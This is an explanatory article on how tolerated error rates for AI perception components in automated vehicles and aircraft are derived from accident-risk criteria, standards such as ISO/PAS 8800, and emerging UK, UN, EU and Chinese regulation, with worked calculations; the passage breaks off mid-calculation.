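# Tolerated error rates and safety performance indicators for AI components

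## What a safety requirement asks of an AI component

An AI component is a part of a technical system that consists of a trained model and the software that prepares the model's input and processes its output. A typical example is a camera-based pedestrian detector in a car. Developers know before release that such a component will keep making mistakes. A safety requirement is a condition that a system or component must meet to keep risk acceptable. For an AI component, it usually limits how often, or by how much, the component may be wrong, and the rest of the system has to keep most of the remaining errors from hurting anyone. After release, manufacturers can monitor the same quantities as safety performance indicators, which are metrics with thresholds. If operating data cross a threshold, this counts as evidence against the argument that the system is safe.

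*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. An example in the paper shows why the limit has to leave room for error. A vehicle must detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m in the distance ahead. No current perception system does this every time, and anyone who tests one for long enough will find cases that break the requirement. Engineers can make those cases rarer, but they can never be certain that the detector will work in every new combination of conditions around the car.

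Read literally, the requirement rules out every detector on the market. Werling and colleagues instead accept that the detector can fail, and use the probability of failure as an input when calculating accident risk for the whole vehicle. When a requirement permits a certain error rate, a single wrong output is not enough to show that the component has violated it.

### Errors, violations, hazards and harm

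People use the word "failure" for at least four different events here, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 40 m ahead and the detector reports 40.3 m. This is an AI error, meaning one output that differs from the correct output, but the BMW requirement allows it. A report of 42 m is also an AI error, and it exceeds the 1 m limit. Whether it violates the component's requirement depends on the wording. If every detection must be within 1 m, this one output is a violation. If 99% of detections must be, the component violates the requirement only when more than 1% of them exceed the limit, which nobody can determine from a single image.

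Hazardous behaviour is something the vehicle does, such as braking too late or braking hard for no reason when traffic is close behind. Harm is the injury that may result.

Any of these can happen without the next. The detector may miss the pedestrian in one image and find her in the following one. It may exceed its permitted error rate for months while radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) make up for it. The car may brake late just as the pedestrian steps back onto the pavement. The later events can also happen without the earlier ones. A detector that stays within its permitted rate still makes errors, and one of them can contribute to a collision. A car can also behave dangerously without any AI error. In another example from Werling and colleagues, nobody has specified that the car must slow for potholes, so nobody looks for the danger or builds in protection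 against it.

Aviation engineers make similar distinctions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines a system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew when it finds one. The neural network gives an incorrect response if it misses the sign in one image. Post-processing software then considers twelve images together and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection. If it does not confirm a sign that is there, the component has malfunctioned. The resulting missing cockpit alert is a "failure condition", aviation's term for a hazard, and the effect to prevent is the aircraft entering a prohibited area. Because the pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign, the safety assessment in the example rates a malfunctioning alert as minor and tolerates it at up to one in 1,000 flight hours.

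The distinction also appears in the car industry's standards. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British Standards Institution, applies the newest of these standards to stop-sign detection. He lists measures the standard requires to ensure that AI components fulfil their safety requirements and, separately, measures to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors". Listing the two separately makes most sense if some errors remain after a component has met its requirements.

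### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

A permitted error rate presupposes that the component has some probability of being wrong. This makes sense for a worn relay, which may work on Monday and stick on Tuesday under the same command. It seems odd at first for a trained model that has stopped learning, because such a model is deterministic. It always gives the same answer for the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong about that input.

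The probability lies in which inputs occur. Nobody can predict the next image from the camera, though some images are more likely than others. Pai defines the model's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

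Take an invented detector that only three images can ever reach. One shows a pedestrian in daylight and makes up 70% of the inputs, one shows her at dusk (25%), and one shows her in fog (5%). The detector finds her in daylight and at dusk and misses her in fog. Its failure probability is

0 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

In the long run it fails on one input in twenty, although nothing inside it is random.

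If the same car drives along a foggy coast, where daylight supplies 50% of the images, dusk 20% and fog 30%, the failure probability rises to 0.30, although the model is unchanged. An error rate therefore describes a model together with its operating domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, and means very little without that domain. For this reason, Pai treats carefully describing how often each input occurs as a key part of defining the domain. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly for real roads and runways. Engineers estimate the failure probability from test images, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those images match the real ones.

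If the detector receives the fog image ten times in a row, it misses the pedestrian all ten times. Errors can therefore occur consecutively even when the overall error rate is 5%.

The sum also gives every wrong answer the same weight, so missing a pedestrian 10 m away in the car's path adds no more than missing one equally often on the far pavement. The failure probability covers only the AI error, and engineers need further analysis to relate it to hazard and harm.

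Pai's use of this probability departs from aviation practice. Aircraft engineers assign numerical failure limits to hardware, but the prevailing guidelines for software deliberately avoid them. These guidelines prescribe a development process that is more rigorous when the possible effects are worse, so that engineers find and correct errors. Pai includes the neural network's insufficient performance alongside random hardware failures in a fault tree, a diagram for calculating how failures of parts combine into a hazard.

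Ordinary software has a failure probability in the same sense, since a bug also causes failures only on certain inputs. The practical difference is that a programmer who finds a bug can usually remove it, whereas retraining a detector on the images it got wrong may improve it but leaves other errors, on inputs that nobody can list. For perception, Werling and colleagues reject the rule that developers must resolve every error they identify, because some failures will remain that are infrequent but still too frequent to neglect.

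### Images, encounters and hours

A rate also needs a denominator. For misses, a rate per image is the share of images showing an object in which the component fails to report it. A rate per encounter is the share of encounters that the component fails, where an encounter is an occasion on which it has to work, such as approaching a stop sign. One encounter usually covers many images. In one example, Werling and colleagues count a sensor as having failed an encounter if it does not detect the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop completely. The sensor can therefore miss the pedestrian in many images without failing the encounter.

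Limits for whole vehicles are often set per hour or per distance. For a lane-keeping assistant with an attentive driver, Werling and colleagues give one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cites a stricter limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a news report on a new China-led standards project. This limit does not apply directly to a detector because, as Li adds, engineers must divide it among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

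Hawkins shows the steps of such a conversion for stop signs. The vehicle-level analysis sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs a car encounters over the same distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the vehicle's decision logic then determine in how many frames the detector must find each sign, and the braking distance determines how early it must do so. He needs all these steps to reach a requirement that a developer can test on images, which in his example is correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 m.

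Pai's aircraft example gives enough numbers to compare the units. The allowance for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes two signs per flight and halves the allowance to 2 × 10⁻⁴, stated per taxi operation. The average flight lasts four hours, so the per-flight allowance is equivalent to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

| Unit | Permitted rate of misses |
|---|---|
| Per image that shows a sign | 0.1 |
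| Per sign approached | 0.0002 |
| Per flight (two signs) | 0.0004 |
| Per flight hour (four-hour flight) | 0.0001 |

All four rows describe the same component meeting the same safety objective. The post-processing needs only six detections in twelve images, so comparing the first row directly with the last would wrongly suggest that the network is a thousand times too unreliable.

The last row equals Li's one in 10,000 hours only by coincidence. Pai's figure concerns a warning that does not come while a pilot is watching for the sign, and Li's concerns incidents in automated driving. Two rates are comparable only if they use the same unit and count the same event.

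Converting a rate per hour into a rate per encounter requires knowing the number of encounters per hour, which depends on where people drive. A car in a town full of stop signs has far more chances to miss one than a car on a motorway. Converting a rate per image into a rate per encounter is harder, because the average does not show how the errors are distributed across encounters. For example, two detectors might each miss 10% of images, with ten images in every encounter. One misses a single image in each encounter, while the other misses none in nine encounters and all ten in the tenth. Only the second detector fails to detect a pedestrian for an entire encounter.

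A detector's false alarm rate is calculated separately from its miss rate, over the images without a pedestrian. On many roads that is nearly every image, so the detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss someone. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a detector that raised a false alarm in just 0.1% of them would raise 108 an hour.

### What the three ISO documents cover

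Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provide the framework for such requirements in road vehicles. The oldest, ISO 26262, deals with faults, meaning hardware that breaks and software that does not meet its specification. Developers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Together, these ratings determine how strict the safety measures must be. Low-risk combinations need only ordinary quality management.

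ISO 21448 covers systems that perform too poorly even though they have no fault. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give an example from hands-off driving, a feature that lets drivers release the steering wheel on suitable roads while they remain responsible for the car. If the perception component wrongly reports that the road is suitable, the feature switches on, the driver lets go, and the feature cannot provide the steering the car needs, although no hardware has broken and no program has crashed. Under ISO 26262, they assigned this hazard to ordinary quality management. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard, with possible injuries classed as "severe and life-threatening", required an assessment of the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. This result comes from a hazard analysis,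 not from crashes, but it shows how a method designed to find faults can miss an AI error.

In practice, the division between the two standards is less clear. Hawkins derives the permitted number of missed stop signs from an analysis in line with ISO 26262, but Abbaspour and colleagues place a miss under ISO 21448 when the detector has not malfunctioned.

The third document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification (PAS) published in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI and ISO 21448 to AI that performs too poorly. It also covers some uses of AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, uses ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because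 the system has no complex sensors.

Several clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 are directly relevant to tolerated errors. Clause 6.7.3 covers the classification of errors by their safety impact, and clause 8.6 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Clause 9.5.4 covers the restriction of insufficient AI outputs, and clause 9.5.5 covers metrics, measurements and threshold design. Annex H lists typical performance metrics for machine learning. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications in vehicles, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so developers have to build a safety argument for each project.

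Users of ISO/PAS 8800 also have to supply the starting numbers, because hazard and risk analysis lie outside its scope. Werling and colleagues see a serious gap here. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the vehicle's accepted risk into performance requirements for components but is vague about the method. ISO/PAS 8800 then assumes this has been done and that the AI component already has error rates and target metrics, or key performance indicators (KPIs). *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), written outside BMW, makes much the same criticism, that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes system-level requirements but offers no specific method for connecting them to a model's performance metrics.

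The severity of this problem depends on whether a driver is supervising. Werling and colleagues think the existing standards work well enough when one is. A simple limiter can then rule out violent steering, the driver can correct milder errors, and field tests can check the failure rate of the whole vehicle. Once the driver is allowed to look away, much of that protection disappears and safety depends more on the perception components.

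ISO is already replacing the 2024 text. It has listed the specification as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026.

 

The online catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, which includes ISO projects, lists two earlier proposals for a revised specification as abandoned. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full international standards in their place. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to set general requirements that later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. ISO's working group on AI safety had already begun a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), in June. All three projects are at an early stage, and the 2024 edition remains the published text.

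## How much accident risk is accepted and how it is divided

The error rates that ISO/PAS 8800 takes as given come from a risk acceptance criterion, the rate of harm considered acceptable for the whole vehicle. Someone has to choose this criterion before engineers can work out how often a detector may miss a pedestrian. Engineers divide the acceptable rate among the situations in which the vehicle could hurt someone, and each share is called a risk budget.

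### Criteria for the whole vehicle

One criterion is that a new system must be no worse than the systems it replaces. French railway engineers call this GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). It suits new signalling on an old line, because the old signalling has an accident record. A self-driving car replaces a human driver, and much of the argument is about which human driver to use as the baseline.

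British regulators usually ask whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A manufacturer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is out of proportion to the benefit, even if the car is already safer than its predecessors. In the United States and the EU, the usual wording is "absence of unreasonable risk". American regulators consider, among other things, how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, find that the British and American approaches are more similar than they look. Under both, regulators mostly ask whether the manufacturer could have reduced one particular risk further, and the overall rate of harm matters less. Neither criterion gives engineers a number to divide among components, so both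 are hard to apply to a detector.

Positive risk balance does produce one. It requires that people come to less harm with the automated system than with human drivers. Koopman and Widen trace it to a German government ethics commission, which proposed it in 2017 as a condition for licensing automated vehicles, and they describe it as the German car industry's guiding principle since then. Werling and colleagues use it for BMW's traffic-jam system, which is a Level 3 system: the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. They count injuries per hour at three levels (light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal) and require at each level that

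k × λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the number of injuries per hour of driving, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The condition must hold at every level, so fewer light injuries cannot make up for additional deaths.

In the example from Werling and colleagues, accident statistics for comparable manual driving show 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The human rate is 150 / 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for severe or worse injuries and 10⁻⁸ per hour for deaths. With a safety factor of 2, chosen here only for illustration, the system would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for severe or worse injuries and 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for deaths. They warn that they chose their examples for clarity and gave up some realism, especially in the numbers. The BMW figures in this section illustrate the method and are not the targets for the car on sale.

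People disagree widely about how large the safety factor should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of releasing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They also cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

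The choice of baseline can matter as much as the factor. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. Comparing a system that drives only on motorways with the average for all roads would make it look far safer than it is. Werling and colleagues point out that restricting a system to easier conditions lowers its risk but can also make the criterion stricter, because human drivers have fewer accidents in those conditions too.

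### From an injury rate to a permitted failure probability

To divide the accepted rate, BMW's engineers list hazard scenarios, which are traffic situations in which some behaviour of the car could hurt people. Many of these situations last only a few seconds, such as another car cutting in. For them the formula is

injury rate = scenario rate × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Each probability assumes that the events before it have happened. The scenario rate can come from data recorded by customers' cars, the collision probability from simulations, and the injury probability from accident statistics and simulated crashes. The probability of hazardous behaviour depends on how well the system works. Engineers set a maximum injury rate and use the other values to calculate the highest probability of hazardous behaviour that stays within it.

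Werling and colleagues work through a partially blocked lane. In a traffic jam, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has come to a stop between two lanes. If the automated car carries on along the middle of its own lane, it hits the obstacle. In the example this situation arises once in 50 hours of driving, or 0.02 times per hour. Without a reaction the collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause

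0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour,

or one death every 500 hours. The budget for this scenario is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human death rate in the earlier example. The permitted failure probability is then

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter,

which is one failure in two million encounters. For a sense of scale, imagine 250,000 such cars, each driving itself for 400 hours a year. Together they would meet two million partially blocked lanes a year, fail at one of them, and cause one death in ten years.

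This limit applies to the car's reaction, and a car cannot react to something it has not detected, so the perception system as a whole may fail at most once in two million encounters. Testing that directly would take about two million successful trials, so BMW combines the outputs of three kinds of sensor by voting.

Some hazardous situations last a long time. For example, a car following a truck for an hour could fail to brake, or even accelerate, at any moment. For such cases, Werling and colleagues replace the first two factors with the share of driving time spent in the situation and the number of failures per hour in it, and keep the rest of the calculation the same.

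Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when one condition, such as speed, affects several factors. Suppose that half of all encounters happen at low speed, where the car always reacts and a collision would kill nobody. In the other half, at high speed, the car fails to react in two encounters per million, and 20% of collisions are fatal. The average failure probability is one in a million and the average chance that a collision would be fatal is 10%, so the product is 10⁻⁷. The correct figure is 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice as high, because all the failures happen at high speed, where collisions can be fatal.

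BMW's example shows the same tendency. At higher speeds, all three sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more distance to brake. Werling and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a first estimate. Where factors depend on each other, they suggest using pessimistic values or narrower scenarios. They later replace the product with a simulation that samples many thousands of individual situations.

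### Accepting, avoiding or limiting a hazard

Werling and colleagues also consider a hazard that leads to no requirement, a tree falling onto the motorway. They assume this happens on German motorways once every five years, which is cautious given a single report in ten years. The tree endangers the automated car only if it lands in the gap between that car and the vehicle ahead. They calculate a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ such events per hour, using the length of the motorway network's lanes and the speed of traffic in a jam. They then assume that the car never reacts and always hits the tree, which is the worst case.

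| Case | Scenarios per hour | P(hazardous behaviour) | P(collision) | P(injury) | Injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane, car never reacts | 2 × 10⁻² | 1 | 1 | 0.1 (fatal) | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Blocked lane, within budget | 2 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.1 (fatal) | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Falling tree, car never reacts | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 (severe) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The result for the tree is 0.4% of the human rate for severe injuries, and the engineers accept it without setting a safety requirement. For this hazard, the detector is allowed to miss every falling tree but only one in two million blocking vehicles. A collision with either is assumed to be equally likely to cause a severe injury, so the difference comes almost entirely from how often the two situations occur.

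Engineers can also remove a hazard by changing the product. Werling and colleagues advise leaving out automatic lane changes if the planned sensors cannot achieve the failure rate that function would need.

The division is provisional. Only the total over all scenarios counts in the end, so engineers can move part of the budget from a scenario that turns out safer than expected to one that turns out worse. But this can't make up for every excess. When Werling and colleagues simulate their first design for the blocked lane, they get 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or worse injuries per hour in this scenario alone, which is more than seven times the human rate from which the budget for the entire system is derived.

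Most of the delay arises because the sensor software waits for confirmation before it requests braking. The engineers could shorten the wait, but the car would then brake more often for things that are not there, and that hazard is present throughout the drive. They could also lower the system's top speed, but the system would then be unavailable too often. Vehicles end up between the lanes because the neighbouring lane is congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it. This brings the example back within budget without improving the detector. The permitted error rate of an AI component thus depends partly on decisions about speed and use that are unrelated to the model.

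### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in other industries have long translated permitted failure rates into classes. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Werling and colleagues reproduce its bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure each time the function has to act | Failures per hour |
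|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column is for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. IEC 61508 treats a function that has to act more than once a year much like one that operates continuously, so the right-hand column applies to the blocked lane. A failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, at 0.02 encounters per hour, gives 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Using the middle column by mistake would make the requirement look twenty times stricter than the strictest band.

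ISO 26262 has its own four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Developers look up the level in a table using the hazard's ratings for severity, frequency and controllability. The blocked lane is rated ASIL B, the second lowest. The two scales do not convert directly, and using the ISO table does not involve calculating a permitted failure probability.

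Both sets of levels determine how rigorously engineers must develop and check a system. Werling and colleagues attribute this indirect approach to the lack of a widely accepted method for proving a software failure rate statistically. A developer whose detector must meet ASIL B therefore knows which precautions to take against programming and hardware faults, but not whether the detector may miss one obstacle in a hundred or one in a million.

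ISO 26262 also contains an unstated acceptance criterion. Werling and colleagues inferred it from the standard's tables and hardware limits, and found that it is of the same order as an older rule, minimum endogenous mortality. Under that rule, a new technical system may add at most a twentieth of the lowest natural death rate of any age group, which is about 2 in 10,000 per year. For someone who drives 400 hours a year, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of driving.

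A fixed, hidden criterion fits badly with a comparison to human drivers. It stays the same however well people drive on a given road. It becomes stricter the more hours a year people use the system, although human drivers don't become safer per hour by driving more. It also applies to each hazard separately, however many there are. If twenty hazards each caused severe injuries at 10⁻⁸ per hour, the total would be 2 × 10⁻⁷, above the human rate in BMW's example. Werling and colleagues propose that a revised standard link ASILs to failure probabilities and let developers set the acceptance criterion separately, as IEC 61508 does.

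Werling and colleagues complain that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already done this work. For the blocked lane, the work required fleet data, crash statistics, a decision about the budget and, after the first simulation, a change to how the car drives. A supplier who follows all three ISO documents may therefore still have no justified number for the detector.

### Whether a better average is enough

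Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, accept that an automated vehicle should have a positive risk balance, but deny that this is enough to make it acceptably safe. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but everyone who still comes to harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians.

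A detector can also meet its overall error limit while missing one group far more often than others. Suppose a detector is allowed to miss 2 in 10,000 pedestrians, and 1% of the pedestrians it encounters use wheelchairs. If it never misses anyone else, it can miss one wheelchair user in fifty and still meet the limit. Koopman and Widen list people with mobility restrictions, people with darker skin and road workers among the groups to whom risk might shift.

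Their second concern is negligence. Courts decide whether a driver was at fault in the case before them, and a good record does not excuse running a red light. Koopman and Widen want the same rule to apply to what they call the computer driver, with the manufacturer held responsible. Under that rule, a manufacturer whose car hit someone after missing a red light could not defend itself by showing that its detector met the permitted error rate. That rate would still be useful as a design target.

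Koopman and Widen also distrust the way companies can calculate the average. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Koopman and Widen would count every crash, because a car that often brakes for no reason may have twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers without being legally at fault. They ask for a lower crash rate than human drivers have, both for crashes that are the vehicle's fault and for crashes overall.

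New equipment can also make automation look safer than it is. If automated cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not, the automated cars may have fewer crashes even if the automation itself increases crashes. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of one driver-supervised feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

The main reply, which Koopman and Widen associate with Kalra and Groves, is that if automated cars are even slightly safer on average, each year of delay allows deaths that the cars would have prevented. This argument depends on knowing that the cars are safer on average. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each, while human drivers in the United States travelled about 74 million miles per death. The companies had driven too little for anyone to measure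 a modest improvement in the death rate.

The British Department for Transport's consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), cites more recent research by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. So in this fleet, the overall reduction did not come from shifting risk from car occupants to these three groups. The figures come from a single operator and do not show whether risk shifted to smaller groups, such as wheelchair users.

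Another reply is to add the missing conditions to the criterion. Under the draft British principles, self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is weaker than the standard in a 2020 European Commission ethics report, cited by Koopman and Widen, that no category of road user should face a higher risk of harm. The British draft also requires that comparisons with human drivers be limited to sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places and circumstances.

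BMW's inequality already has to hold separately for light, severe and fatal injuries, and engineers could also apply it separately to pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants. In practice, smaller groups have fewer accidents to compare, so it takes longer to find out whether the inequality holds. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single average, but it does not justify abandoning numerical limits.

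### Numerical targets in regulation

The British government considered a numerical target and decided against it. Respondents had suggested requiring vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to perform about as well as the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport answers that pilot schemes in Britain will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. Koopman and Widen report a British rate of one death per 192 million miles, at which human drivers would cause about 0.005 deaths in a million miles. The department adds that safety varies between types of road, that some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and that accident figures become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

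These are strong reasons against making authorisation depend on observed accidents, but weaker reasons against setting a target accident rate for design. BMW's engineers estimate their system's accident rate before release by combining data on sensors, traffic and injuries, and they need an overall target to know when to stop improving the system.

The draft sets the standard at the level of "careful and competent human drivers" and describes how such drivers behave, rather than giving a number. The Department for Transport regards this as stricter than the average human driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted people. In the department's summary of responses (2026) to an earlier call for evidence, critics argue that the standard is not strict enough because people expect far more from automated vehicles than from human drivers, as they do from trains and aircraft. Some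 also find "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to apply. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was to close on 9 September 2026, and the final principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027.

The United Nations rules follow a similar course. A UN forum adopted two identical sets of rules on 24 June 2026, one for each of two international agreements, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Countries in one of these, the 1958 agreement, recognise each other's approvals. The UN's formal notice (2026) gives them six months to object, and the forum's officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

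The UN regulation requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes the safety case as the core of the rules, since the manufacturer must use it to demonstrate that any remaining risk is below an unreasonable level. The manufacturer does most of the work of deciding what that level means in injuries per hour, and the authority then judges whether the argument is convincing.

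Under the EU's regulation on driverless vehicles, the manufacturer declares that its system is free from unreasonable risk. Once the approval authority is satisfied with the evidence, the remaining risk counts as acceptable. In its comments on the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that manufacturers could define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles, and argued that public authorities should set them.

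For automated parking, the EU is stricter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car that parks itself to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, though it does not limit AI errors themselves. Permitting no collisions is more realistic here because such a car may not exceed 30 km/h and can usually stop in time. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

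China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and for Level 4, at which the car no longer depends on a driver to take over. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standards will contain more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules.

How the UN rules treat individual errors depends partly on guidance that experts were still drafting in spring 2026. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering association SAE proposed clarifying that a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and the severity of its effects shows that it is one. The proposal would allow the rules to be interpreted with tolerated error rates in mind, but a manufacturer could use it only after working out which errors can hurt someone.

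## Which AI errors can lead to an accident

Most objects around a car never affect how it drives. Missing a van parked on the far side of the road is an AI error, but the car would have driven the same way if its detector had found the van.

An object can also lie in the car's path without changing what the car does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes experiments with a braking controller that keeps its speed, slows down or brakes hard, depending on which object requires the strongest braking. Once the controller is braking hard for one vehicle, missing a second makes no difference because it has no stronger action. In three collections of recorded drives, only 10–24% of the images required any braking.

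Even a wrong decision may do no harm. If the car overlooks a vehicle ahead that is pulling away, the gap grows anyway. Braking for something that is not there may cause a collision if another car is close behind, but not on an empty road.

Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often a change in detection affects the braking decision. They ran the same detector at low and high resolution on 3,376 images from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and scored the resulting braking commands against what each scene required. The higher resolution changed the score on 273 images, about 8%.

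### Errors that overstate or understate danger

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye, 2022) defines which errors matter in terms of the planner, the software that chooses the car's manoeuvres based on the perception system's output. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error that overstates danger (Type I) | The perception system reports a more dangerous object than the real one | A false alarm, or a vehicle reported as nearer than it is |
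| Error that understates danger (Type II) | The perception system reports a less dangerous object than the real one | A miss, or a vehicle reported as farther away than it is |
| Safety-relevant error | The error changes the planner's decision about an emergency manoeuvre | The car fails to brake hard when it must, or brakes hard for no reason |
| Severe error | A safety-relevant error that can cause a collision with severe or fatal injuries | A missed stationary car on a motorway |
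| Potentially dangerous situation | A traffic situation in which a perception error will cause a collision | The car is approaching a stationary vehicle |

To count safety-relevant errors, Oboril and colleagues need a rule for when the car has to brake. They take the minimum following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. An error that understates danger counts if

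perceived distance > required distance > real distance.

Suppose the required distance is 60 m and the vehicle ahead is 50 m away. If the detector reports 65 m, the planner treats the gap as safe, so the error can lead to an accident. If the detector reports 55 m, the distance is still wrong, but the planner brakes. If the detector misses the vehicle, the perceived distance is infinite, so this error can also lead to an accident.

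### From an accident rate to a permitted error rate

A collision requires both an error and a situation in which the error matters. Oboril and colleagues assume that the two are independent, so they can multiply:

accident rate = error rate × P(dangerous situation)

They do this separately for errors that overstate danger and errors that understate it, then add the results. If a detector made ten severe errors in 1,000 hours and a fifth of the driving time was dangerous, an average of two of those errors would end in a collision.

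For German motorways, they estimated the second factor from highD, a set of drone recordings that covers 150 hours of traffic. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was slowing down, or if the car behind could reach it within five seconds. The shares differ by speed:

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
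| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1 | | 0.199 |

Cars on these motorways are therefore in a potentially dangerous situation about a fifth of the time. Most often, they are catching up with a slower vehicle that is driving at a constant speed.

The target comes from accident statistics. In 2019, German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one in about 1.3 × 10⁵ hours, which Oboril and colleagues round to 10⁵. The permitted rate of severe misses is then

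10⁻⁵ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

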